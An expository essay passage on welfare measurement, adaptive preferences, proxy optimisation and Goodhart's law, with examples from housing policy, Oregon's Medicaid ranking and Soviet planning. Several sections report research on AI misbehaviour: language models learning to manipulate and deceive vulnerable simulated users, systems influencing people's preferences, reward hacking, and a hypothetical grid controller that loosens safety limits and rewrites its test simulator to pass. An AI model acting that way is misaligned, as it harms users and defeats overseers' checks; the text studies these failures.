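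Chang, Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden later objected more narrowly that, without further assumptions, the theorem covers only the choices of a single society with fixed preferences. Social choice theorists usually take welfarism to mean that the same rule must apply whatever people's utility functions are. Kaplow and Shavell agree but consider this beside the point, because the fairness principles they criticise already use information other than utility within a single society. The theorem may also not need its continuity assumption. *Kaplow–Shavell welfarism without continuity* (Woo 2018) rebuilds it on a weaker condition that stops small errors from having magnified effects.

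The theorem poses only a limited threat to autonomy. If the residents cared about being consulted, their utilities would already reflect it, so the conflict concerns only the extra weight that the planner gives to consultation. Requiring consent rarely conflicts with the Pareto principle, because people who all prefer an outcome will usually agree to it. Rights that nobody may waive, such as a right not to sell oneself into servitude, do conflict with the principle, and their defenders have to accept this conflict.

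### Preferences shaped by circumstances

All of this takes people's preferences as given. Suppose that when Ana first lived with damp, she would have scored Leave at 2 and Move at 9. Ten years later, she has stopped hoping for anything better and scores them at 5 and 6. The damp and the asthma are no better, but the benefit of moving her, as measured by her scores, has fallen from 7 points to 1. A planner who maximises the sum will therefore spend the money on someone who has not lowered their expectations.

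The philosopher Jon Elster named this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be a standard of justice if those wants adjust to what people can get. He distinguished this adjustment, which happens without the person noticing, from deliberately training oneself to want different things. For example, a tenant who can no longer travel and takes up painting on purpose has chosen to change what they want.

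Sen cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with about one widow in forty, although widows were an especially deprived group. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a woman in Kerala who carried bricks for decades. She was paid less than men and had no chance of promotion to a skilled job, but she did not complain. A planner who measured satisfaction would find little wrong in either case. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities gives the planner a standard that does not depend on what people have learned to expect.

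But the same standard makes it easy to dismiss what poor people say. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), argues that accepting deprivation is often a sensible bargain rather than a failure of autonomy. A woman who eats last may know that she is undernourished but need the goodwill of her husband's family. Someone who treats her preference as a distortion overlooks both her reasoning and her dependence on the family, which is what needs to change.

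Khader reserves the term "adaptive preference" for preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably change in better ones. On this account, a preference that seems adaptive is a reason to investigate and talk to the person before anyone overrides it. Elster offers a related test. If someone is free both to do a thing and not to do it, necessity can't explain why they want to do it. The council could therefore offer Ana a dry flat for three months while keeping her old one open. Her choosing to go back would be much better evidence of what she wants than her answers to a survey, though ten years of habit might still affect her choice.

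A capability account makes such an offer easier to justify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen and Nussbaum usually aim at what people are able to do rather than what they actually do, to avoid imposing one kind of good life. The council can therefore owe Ana access to a dry flat without making her live in it. Nussbaum accepts, however, that some paternalism may be unavoidable.

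### When a maximiser can change what people want

Ana's preferences adapted without anyone intending it. A planner who maximises satisfaction has a reason to bring about the same change deliberately. Suppose the council can either repair the flats or run a cheap campaign to persuade tenants that damp is normal:

| | Score by present preferences | Score by later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the flats | 6 | 6 |
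| Persuade tenants that damp is normal | 2 | 7 |

If the planner uses the preferences people will have afterwards, it will choose the campaign. Using present preferences avoids this, but it also rules out many good changes. A child who hates music lessons might score a year of them at 3 and a year without them at 5, but come to love music and score the lessons at 9 after taking them. Requiring an option to rank higher under both sets of preferences would block both the campaign and the lessons.

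Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem for AI systems in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In the standard model of a system that acts over time, each action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. They let the system's actions change the person's reward function too, and showed that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. They compared eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise, and every one either allowed undesirable influence or made the system too cautious, much like the rules for the campaign and the music lessons.

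Making a system short-sighted somewhat reduces its incentive to influence people, because the benefits often come only later. But it makes the system worse at anything that takes planning, and it doesn't prevent influence that works quickly. In 2022 Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed training a system on a score that leaves out whatever it gains by changing sensitive things such as people's preferences. This removes the reason to manipulate anyone, though the system may still change people's preferences by accident.

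Language models have shown related behaviour. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models to get positive feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify them and treat the others normally. Filtering the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The simulated users did not have lasting preferences, so the experiment shows that models can learn to win people's approval by manipulating them, which is not quite the same as changing what people want.

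Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that developers should try to promote human flourishing as well as prevent harm. But they warn against treating well-being as a function to maximise instead of something people work out for themselves. They think users should be able to choose which goals a system helps them pursue, or choose a system that simply follows instructions. On this view, an assistant that reminds Ana to exercise at her request has her consent, but one that quietly steers her towards a healthier life is imposing its designer's values.

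Consent is a good reason to allow the first kind of assistant, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of influence. If Ana talks to the assistant every day for a year and then renews her permission, her decision may partly reflect what the assistant has taught her to want.

### London and Heidari's model of assistance

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) use the capability approach to define when an AI system helps someone and when it wrongs them. They start from Sen's model of what people can achieve with their resources, and add social conditions such as public transport and norms about dress. They define a person's "real freedom" as the set of attainable lives that meet a minimum level of every basic capability, and suggest using Nussbaum's list of capabilities. A person's "maximal life plans" are the attainable lives that no other attainable life beats on the person's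 own informed and considered values. Many lives can be maximal at once because each gets several scores that are not combined into a total.

An interaction with someone is permissible only if it meets two conditions:

1. It does not leave the person without any attainable life that meets all the minimum levels.
2. For each of the person's maximal life plans, some life that is at least as good by all of the person's values remains attainable.

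Suppose Cai values housing and company, and the minimum level for each is 2. Cai's present life scores 2 for housing and 8 for company. Repair would raise housing to 4 and leave company at 8, so it satisfies both conditions. The original version of Move, with flats an hour apart, would raise housing to 8 but lower company to 5. If the council imposed it, it would satisfy the first condition but violate the second, because Cai would have lost some company, and no gain in housing can make up for that.

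London and Heidari also distinguish trivial benefits from meaningful ones. A smart speaker that saves someone from reaching for a phone benefits them only in a weak sense. A meaningful benefit must improve the person's real freedom or their maximal life plans, as Repair does for Cai. If we read their formula as requiring a gain in some respect and no loss in any other, then, oddly, an offer to move that left Cai free to stay would not count as advancing Cai's life plans. Their explanation in words is broader and includes new ways of pursuing a plan that leave the old ones open.

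The second condition is hard to apply when several people are involved. If Ana and Ben gladly accept flats elsewhere, Cai loses their company. London and Heidari define an interaction as anything that changes a person's resources, characteristics or social conditions, so Ana's decision to leave may count as an impermissible interaction with Cai. They leave for later work the question of whose interests should come first. The council would need an answer, such as a rule that Cai may refuse to move but may not stop Ana from moving.

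Their account of paternalism begins with two friends talking on a subway platform. One of them wants to go uptown but absent-mindedly steps onto a downtown train, and the other pulls them off. London and Heidari consider such interference justified if it meets four conditions:

- The helper knows what the person would choose if they were informed and thinking clearly.
- The person is missing a fact that would change their choice.
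- There is no way to tell them in time.
- The interference does not burden them more than the mistake would.

If Ana refused a new flat because of a false rumour about damp, the council could show her the survey, so it would not be justified in forcing her. The conditions are easier to meet when people ask for the restriction. London and Heidari's examples include software that stops someone from sending messages while drunk, and a system that blocks calls from scammers. They think justified restrictions are rare, since helpers often misjudge what other people value. For example, an adult child who installs a monitor in a parent's home may put safety first when the parent would put privacy first.

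The same model separates other wrongs that designers often group together as unfairness or bias. If the council threatened to cut off the heating unless the residents left, it would be coercing them, because it has no right to make them worse off in that way. If it hid the fact that they could stay, it would be deceiving them. If it pressed them to leave so that it could profit from the land, regardless of the effect on their lives, it would be exploiting them. London and Heidari treat domination as the general form of these wrongs, in which one party has enough power over a person's information or circumstances to get the choice it wants, whether or not that choice fits the person's values. Unjustified paternalism is also a form of domination, even when the motive is kind.

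These definitions give designers a set of checks but no quantity to maximise, and London and Heidari do not intend anyone to automate them. The definitions also treat a person's values as fixed. If an assistant persuaded Cai to stop caring about company, and the council then asked about Cai's values again, the forced move would pass the second condition. The model needs a separate rule about influence to protect people from a system that learns what they value while talking to them.

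### Pricing rights and manipulation

The First Welfare Theorem gives conditions under which people's free choices lead to an efficient outcome. If there is a market for everything that matters to people, everyone takes prices as given, and everyone could always be made slightly better off, then no feasible change to a competitive equilibrium can make someone better off without making someone else worse off. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) extends the theorem to economies where AI systems buy things for people, influence what they want or perhaps have welfare of their own.

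In the usual version, a person's welfare depends on the goods they consume. Perrier writes it as W(x, r, s), where x is the person's goods, r their rights and s the state of institutions, such as the rules on liability and manipulation. A separate rule settles in advance whose welfare counts. Perrier does not claim that any current AI system has welfare, but the model allows for that possibility.

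The proof follows the traditional one. Suppose some feasible alternative is better for Ana and no worse for anyone else. Ana's bundle of goods and rights in that alternative must cost more than her present one, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's must cost at least as much as their present one, because otherwise they could have bought something slightly better with the money left over. So the alternative costs more in total. This contradicts the fact that, in equilibrium, no feasible allocation costs more at current prices than the present one.

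The theorem's conclusion follows largely from its assumptions. Every right that affects welfare must have a price, be assigned to someone or have institutional protection. An AI system that acts for a person must choose as that person's welfare requires, or its errors must be priced and corrected. Buyers must be able to tell what they are getting. The theorem also assumes that nobody manipulates another person's beliefs or preferences unless prices compensate for it or institutions govern it. If all this holds, the old proof works with a longer list of goods.

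Perrier therefore presents the theorem partly as a way to find out which assumption has failed. In one example, a company sells a cheap AI service and also shapes its customers' attention and preferences. The market for the service clears, but the price leaves out the effect on the customers, so the theorem no longer shows that the outcome is efficient. Perrier suggests a corrective charge equal to the harm, like a pollution tax, but this charge is much harder to set. If the service has changed what Ana wants, she may have objected strongly beforehand and be delighted now, and the model doesn't specify which preference should determine the compensation.

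Perrier also derives a limit on the harm from an AI shopper that misjudges how much a bundle of goods is worth to a person. The person loses at most twice the system's largest error in scoring any bundle they can afford, where the error is the gap between the score and the bundle's real value to them. If the system is never wrong by more than 0.5, the person loses at most 1. Suppose the best bundle is worth 10 but the system scores it at 9.6, while another is worth 9.2 and the system scores it at 9.7. The system buys the second, and the person loses 0.8. The limit is useful only if someone can measure welfare on the system's scale and knows how wrong the system can be.

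Even when all the assumptions hold, efficiency in this sense is little evidence that people have enough autonomy. Perrier compares outcomes while holding fixed the rights that institutions assign or protect. Suppose tenants have no right to refuse a move, and the law doesn't let them buy one. The equilibrium can still be efficient, because the theorem's comparison includes only outcomes in which they lack that right. If the law does let them buy one, a tenant who can't afford it may still be moved, and that outcome can also be efficient.

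## What goes wrong when an incomplete measure is maximised

A surveyor's report on a housing estate is incomplete if it covers damp and leaves out the residents' friendships, but the omission doesn't harm those friendships. The same omission can do harm once the council adopts the damp score as its objective. A council that maximises the score has a reason to move money and staff time from things the score leaves out to things it covers.

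Suppose the council has £50,000 a year to divide between repairs and a common room where residents can eat together. Spending r thousand pounds on repairs gives residents √r units of benefit from drier flats, and spending c thousand pounds on the room gives them √c units from company. Their welfare is the sum of the two, but the council measures only the benefit from drier flats.

| Repairs | Common room | Dryness (scored) | Company (unscored) | Welfare |
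|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £49,000 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| £25,000 | £25,000 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| £49,000 | £1,000 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| £50,000 | £0 | 7.07 | 0 | 7.07 |

The score and welfare both rise from the first row to the second, so the council's early experience gives it good reason to trust the score. After that, welfare falls while the score keeps rising. The last £1,000 raises dryness by 0.07 and reduces the residents' company by one unit, but the council sees only the gain in dryness.

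The harm arises because the two goods compete for the same money. If a charity paid for the common room, the council could maximise dryness without affecting company. Company might even improve if people with dry flats invited their neighbours round more often.

Caring somewhat about the unscored good reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure and reward. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI systems that respond partly to an evaluator's score and partly to what the designer wants. If an official in the housing example gives dryness its full weight but company only half, they spend £40,000 on repairs and £10,000 on the room, and welfare is 9.49 instead of 10.

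Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI systems use more tools, because designers also have to check how the tools work together. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. If evaluators' resources grow more slowly than the number of pairs that matter, the share of qualities they check falls towards zero. But this share gives every quality equal weight, so the loss may be much smaller than the fall in the share if evaluators check the most important qualities first.

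### When the loss has no limit

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, first presented in 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked how bad the loss can get. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the person cannot have unlimited amounts of everything, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise that objective as far as it can.

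If the process settles, every attribute the measure leaves out ends at its lowest level. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it further to gain a little more of something the measure includes.

Maximising an incomplete measure need not be disastrous. In their example, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four levels, none of which can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement raises those two to about 7.07 each and reduces the other two to zero. Utility falls from 16 to about 14.1, while the best possible total is 20.

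Under two further conditions, optimisation eventually pushes the person below any given level of utility, however low. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one attribute missing from the measure must be able to fall far enough. The residents' loss is limited because the common room can't get worse than empty. Pollution or debt fits the theorem better, though the theorem doesn't establish how far any particular missing attribute can fall in practice.

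One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to make the robot leave unchanged every attribute the objective doesn't mention, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. This works in the model, but a designer who forgot to include an attribute in the objective may also fail to protect it.

The other remedy is to let the person revise the objective at regular intervals. In the housing example, when repairs get £1,000 and the room gets £49,000, an extra pound does seven times as much good on repairs. The council could score dryness for now and stop when each gets £25,000. In general, the person should score whatever matters most at the margin and change the objective before that stops being true. Improvement is guaranteed only if the robot moves slowly and never wastes resources. Without the rule against waste, the robot could destroy a great deal of something unscored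 for a tiny gain in the score, and the safest course would be to switch it off at once. In the model, using both remedies leads to the best possible outcome, but the person must be able to see the levels of the unscored attributes.

### Errors, omissions and gaming

People often explain such failures by Goodhart's law (named after the economist Charles Goodhart), the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law covers several problems that need different remedies.

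A measure may contain random error. If the council picks the flats with the worst readings from an unreliable damp meter, it will pick some where the meter happened to read high. Repeating the readings reduces this error but doesn't fix omissions, since even a perfect damp meter doesn't measure whether a tenant has company. Gaming is a separate problem, in which people change their behaviour to affect the measure. A landlord might run heaters before an inspection, and Soviet factories gamed their output targets. A measure that is gamed might have worked well if nobody had known about it, and unannounced inspections could help.

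When measurement error is random, the effect of choosing the highest-scoring options depends on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form. Suppose that true quality and measurement error are unrelated, that both follow bell curves centred on zero, and that quality has four times the variance of error. An option that scores 10 is then worth 8 on average, and one that scores 20 is worth 16. The planner gets less than the score suggests, on average, but is still right to choose the higher-scoring option.

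Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme values much more often than light-tailed ones. If the measure's errors are heavy-tailed and quality isn't, the highest scores belong mostly to options with huge errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors also tend to occur with low quality, so selecting for ever higher scores drives true quality towards zero.

This matters for chatbots because developers often train them to score highly on a learned reward while penalising them for drifting far from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the reward's errors have heavy tails, a chatbot can get an enormous reward despite this penalty without being any more useful than the original. The reward models tested in the paper seemed to have light tails, so this failure is more of a concern for future reward models.

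### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A measure can also track welfare well in ordinary conditions but fail in unusual ones. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describe self-driving cars that help to regulate traffic. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys, so speed looks like a good objective. But in the paper's simulation, cars trained to maximise speed made journeys worse. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising a system for reaching situations that are rare under ordinary behaviour, which improved true performance in four realistic settings.

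Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead prepare for the worst true objective that would fit the observed correlation. They prove that

true gain ≥ r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(D − p²)

where r is the correlation under ordinary behaviour, p is the gain on the measure, and D is how far the new behaviour has drifted from the old. Both gains are in standard deviations. With r = 0.8 and p = 1, a drift of 1.25 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. With a drift of 5 the bound is −0.4, so the same measured gain could hide a loss. The guarantee lapses altogether if the system does something that never happens under ordinary behaviour. That is a serious limit, because people often want an optimiser precisely so that it will find something new.

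In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare a capable system that maximises an incomplete measure with an untrained system that acts at random. The untrained system is useless but too incompetent to do much damage. To keep the capable system above a chosen safety threshold, its designer must supply at least K/a bits of information about what people want. Here a is the highest chance that any particular outcome is within the system's reach, and K grows as good outcomes become rarer.

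Marklund and colleagues conclude that the amount is prohibitive, but that conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If the threshold is 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, an arbitrary goal would yield about 0.01, and a is one in a million, the formula requires about 2.3 million bits, which is less than many photographs. They think that describing a single outcome could take terabytes and that a designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes, but the theorem doesn't establish those figures. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but doubt that it helps much.

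They also prove that some limited amount of optimisation can do better than random behaviour, even with little information about what people want. This supports restraint, such as the soft maximisation that Heitzig and Potham use, but a designer can't work out from the proof how much optimisation is safe.

### Oregon's ranking of medical treatments

In 1989 the Oregon legislature created a commission to rank medical services by importance. The state wanted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, from those below 58% of the federal poverty line to everyone below it. To pay for this, the state would cover only the services that ranked highly enough. According to *Priority setting in health care*, the commission arranged 11 public hearings, 47 town meetings and a telephone survey before it produced a ranking.

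The commission's measure of benefit was essentially the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), equal to one year in full health. Analysts give each state of health a weight, usually from 0 for death to 1 for full health, and multiply the weight by the years spent in that state. A treatment that raises a patient's health weight from 0.5 to 0.75 for eight years produces 0.25 × 8 = 2 QALYs. The commission took its weights from the telephone survey and ranked treatments by cost per unit of benefit, from lowest to highest.

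The list came out in 1990. The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991) reported that treatments for thumb-sucking and acute headaches ranked much higher than treatment for cystic fibrosis, a serious inherited disease. The physician David Hadorn published the figures behind some other odd neighbours on the list in 1991:

| Treatment | Cost | Gain in weight | Years | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
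| Capping a tooth | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | $119 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | $118 |
| Splint for a jaw joint | $99 | 0.16 | 5 | $123 |
| Removing an inflamed appendix | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | $123 |

An ectopic pregnancy, which develops outside the womb, can kill the woman. The state could cap about 105 teeth for the price of one operation to treat it, and by this measure the caps together did about as much good as saving her life. Treatments ranked this close together would usually both be covered or both be refused, so the low ranking of cystic fibrosis treatment was the greater practical danger. The commissioners found the rankings unacceptable, the public protested, and the commission abandoned the method.

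Hadorn blamed the method itself, because people feel a special duty to rescue someone whose life is in danger and cost per QALY ignores that duty. Others blamed bad data, with some justification. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the 1990 ranking with published cost-effectiveness estimates and found practically no correlation (−0.08). The 1991 list, which no longer ranked treatments mainly by cost-effectiveness, had a correlation of 0.39. Better data would probably have changed the rank of many treatments, but it could not have settled whether capping enough teeth is worth as much as saving a life.

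For the new list, the commission first ranked broad categories of care, such as maternity care, using public input and its own judgement. It then ordered treatments within each category by benefit (State of Oregon, 1991), using cost only to break ties. Commissioners also moved items by hand. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, found in *OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992) that the order of the 709 items ultimately depended on the commissioners' judgement. The legislature approved enough money to cover the first 587, and the first treatment left out was surgery for a slipped disc (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

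The federal government, which had to approve the plan, refused in August 1992. Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, reproduces the letter in which the government objected that the list partly assumed that a disabled person's life was worth less. QALYs can easily have this effect. If a treatment extends two people's lives by ten years each, and one has a disability that gives each year a weight of 0.6, a planner counts 6 QALYs for that person and 10 for the other. Oregon argued that the survey had only limited influence on the new list. But according to the letter, replacing the survey's weights with a constant 0.5 would have moved more than 120 services by at least 30 places.

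The commission had noticed that people who had lived with a health problem rated it as less severe than others did. The letter concluded that people without a disability systematically underrate life with one. A planner worried about adaptive preferences might instead distrust the ratings of people who had adapted. Either group could be wrong, so the choice of whom to ask already affects whose life the measure favours.

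Oregon introduced a ranked list of treatments in February 1994 and later returned to a formula, this time with more factors. The state's *Prioritization Methodology* describes multiplying scores for factors including healthy life, suffering and effects on the wider population by a weight for each category of care. The state says the weights rank treatments appropriately in most cases.

### The choices inside a prediction

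A planner can also score a decision by how well it predicts an outcome. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan criticise this practice in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), where they define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and making decisions about them on that basis. A court does this when it uses a predicted risk of reoffending to decide who waits for trial in jail. They examined eight prominent applications and found that the same objections applied to all of them.

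One objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Suppose a council can help only one of two tenants avoid eviction. Help would lower Ana's chance of eviction from 80% to 75% and Ben's from 40% to 10%. If the council uses a perfect predictor of risk and helps the tenant at highest risk, it will choose Ana, although helping Ben would reduce the chance of eviction by six times as much. A better model of the benefits from help would answer this objection, but the council would need evidence about what happens to similar tenants with and without it. Wang and colleagues also object that the outcome in the data often differs from the one that matters, that many social outcomes are hard to predict, and that people change their behaviour in response to predictions.

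Benjamin Laufer, Thomas Gilbert and Helen Nissenbaum extend the criticism to optimisation in general in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023). Someone has to decide what the planner can change, what counts as a constraint, whose goals to include and which approximations are acceptable. If the council lists only Repair and Move, the best option on its list may be worse than finding new flats on a single street, and calling that option "optimal" hides the fact that nobody considered the alternative. Phil Tinline adds in *The Cult of Optimization*, published in The Ideas Letter, that deciding what to leave out is itself political, and that businesses can dismiss harm to workers or suppliers as irrelevant to their objective.

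### Whether a better objective is the cure

A defender of optimisation can accept all these examples and reply that the objectives should be improved. If company matters, the council should include it in the score. Even a rough correction can help a lot. In the common-room example, giving company half its proper weight raises welfare from 7.07 to 9.49, which recovers more than four-fifths of the loss.

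A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues supports this reply. They examined a program that selected patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. When the researchers predicted a combination of health and costs instead, the disparity fell by 84%.

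The defender can also ask what critics would do instead. George Dantzig, who developed a leading method of optimisation for the US Air Force in 1947, complained that leaders without a clear objective merely claimed to have considered all the alternatives. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (Kloumann and Tygert, 2020) proposes relying more on prohibitions, as the law does, and revising them quickly when problems appear. But prohibitions can be incomplete too, and Laidlaw and colleagues point out that constraints only shift the problem of specification elsewhere.

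The reply is weaker when nobody knows what is missing until the damage appears. Marklund and colleagues imagine a system that runs an energy grid and must minimise the number of power cuts while passing tests in a simulator. Many cuts are safety shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety limits, then changes the simulator so that it can still pass the tests. The designer can forbid both tricks after discovering them, but a capable system may find others, and the first trick could already have caused a blackout.

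Adding a missing good to the objective can also create a new problem if that good is measured badly. If the council scores companionship by attendance at official events, it may close the common room to pay for them. Adding goods also doesn't remove the need to decide how much weight each one gets.

The case for improving the objective is therefore strongest when someone can see the harm early and undo it. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the program's scores with patients' actual health, and the developer could change the program. The council could reopen the common room next year if it noticed nobody was eating together. But if it had scored only the quality of the flats and moved the residents across the city, adding friendship to the formula a year later would not bring Cai's neighbours back.

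## Planning an economy by maximising welfare

A planner who runs a whole economy needs a weight for everything it produces, whereas a council that scores flats needs weights for only a few goods, such as dryness and company. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out how to find the best plan once somebody has supplied the weights.

His method, linear programming, maximises a weighted sum of outputs subject to limits on inputs. Suppose an economy makes only coats and sheets. A coat takes 3 hours of labour and 3 metres of cloth, and a sheet takes 1 hour and 2 metres. The planner has 90 hours and 120 metres. If x is the number of coats and y the number of sheets, the limits are:

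- Labour: 3x + y ≤ 90
- Cloth: 3x + 2y ≤ 120

The planner gives a coat a weight of 9 and a sheet a weight of 4, and therefore maximises the score 9x + 4y, where x is the number of coats and y is the number of sheets. If the economy makes only coats, the labour runs out after 30 of them and the score is 270. If it makes only sheets, the cloth runs out after 60 and the score is 240. The best plan is 20 coats and 30 sheets, which uses up both inputs and scores 300.

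The calculation also gives each input a shadow price, the amount by which the best score would rise if the planner had one more unit. With 91 hours of labour instead of 90, the planner could make 20⅔ coats and 29 sheets and score 302 instead of 300, so an hour has a shadow price of 2. A metre of cloth has a shadow price of 1. At these prices, the inputs for a coat are worth 9 and those for a sheet are worth 4, the same as the weights of the two goods in the score. A workshop that needs 4 hours per coat would use inputs worth 11 to make a coat worth 9, so its manager could tell from the prices alone that it should stop.

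Shadow prices look like facts about technology, but they depend on the weights too:

| Weight of a coat | Weight of a sheet | Best plan | Shadow price of an hour | Shadow price of a metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 60 sheets | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 20 coats, 30 sheets | 2 | 1 |
| 13 | 4 | 30 coats | 4.33 | 0 |

An extra hour of labour is worth nothing in the first row and 4.33 in the last, although the workers, the cloth and the production methods are the same.

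Kantorovich avoided choosing weights by asking planners to maximise output of a "given assortment", in which the ratio between goods is fixed. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, objects that this only replaces the problem of choosing weights with that of choosing the ratio. If the planner wants two coats for every three sheets, the best plan is again 20 coats and 30 sheets. If the planner wants one coat for every six sheets, it is 8 coats and 48 sheets, with 18 hours of labour left over. Whoever chooses the ratio also decides that an extra sheet without its share of a coat is worth nothing.

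The Soviet Union never came close to planning its economy this way. Its planners mostly gave factories output targets, which managers met in whatever way was easiest. Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories made the heaviest chandeliers they could because the plan measured their output in tonnes. Managers also had a reason to hide what their factories could do, since a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year. Shalizi notes that a planner can allow for random errors in the data but has no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie.

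### Whether a computer could find the plan

According to the economist Alec Nove, the Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi reports that in 2012 a desktop computer could solve a linear programme with that many variables in a few minutes. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With 1,000 places, which Shalizi thinks is a very low figure, the plan has 12 billion variables.

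The guaranteed running time of the best methods then available grew roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of variables. A thousand times as many variables would therefore take about 30 billion times as long. Even if the smaller problem took one second, the larger would take about a thousand years. Calculating only the prices and leaving the quantities to factories would not have helped, because nobody knew how to find the prices faster than the whole plan.

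Newer algorithms have much better guarantees. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song showed that a linear programme can be solved in time that grows only about as fast as the time needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices, which was then about n^2.37. At that rate, Shalizi's one second becomes about five months instead of a thousand years. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 2.25. If linear programming could match that exponent, the five months would fall to about nine weeks.

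But these exponents describe how running time grows on very large problems, and the fastest methods in theory are often too cumbersome to use. The practical value of the November result will depend on efficient implementations on real hardware, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

That day OpenAI also released two results about linear programming itself, which Sophie Huiberts describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). The first is a strongly polynomial algorithm, an efficient one whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. Shalizi's difficulty comes from the number of variables, so the algorithm doesn't remove it. The second shows that some high-dimensional shapes have pairs of corners that no short path along the edges connects,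 which limits methods that search by moving from corner to corner. Neither result changes how long a planner's software would take today.

Software designed for very large problems has made more practical difference. In 2025 David Applegate and colleagues tested PDLP, a solver in Google's open-source optimisation library, on eleven problems with between 125 million and 6.3 billion non-zero coefficients. It solved eight of them to within 1% of the best score in six days on one machine. If each of Shalizi's 12 billion variables appeared in ten constraints, his plan would have 120 billion coefficients, about twenty times as many as the largest problem tested. That is still too many for one machine, but a thousand years now looks like much too pessimistic an estimate for solving a linear plan.

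Real production isn't linear, however. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew, a runway and much of its fuel even when few people are on board, so a plan can't include half a flight at half the cost. Fixed costs like these are common, and no known method quickly solves every planning problem that includes them.

### What the planner would have to know

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist planner could not calculate costs. Suppose one way of making a coat uses more labour and another uses more machinery. A firm can compare their costs at market prices. If the state owns all the machinery, nobody buys or sells it, so it has no market price and the planner can't tell which method wastes less.

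The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find suitable prices by trial and error. The board would lower the price of coats if they piled up in warehouses and raise it if they ran out. *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, by Boettke, Candela and Truitt, quotes the American socialist Robert Heilbroner's recollection that economists of the time thought Lange had won. In 1990, as communism was collapsing in eastern Europe, Heilbroner wrote that Mises had been right.

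Friedrich Hayek answered Lange in 1945 by arguing that much of the knowledge needed to use resources well is held only by the people on the spot, who may not be able to put it into words. A price lets others act on this knowledge without having it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users use less without needing to know why. Lange's last reply, published in 1967 after his death, was that computers had made the planner's task easy.

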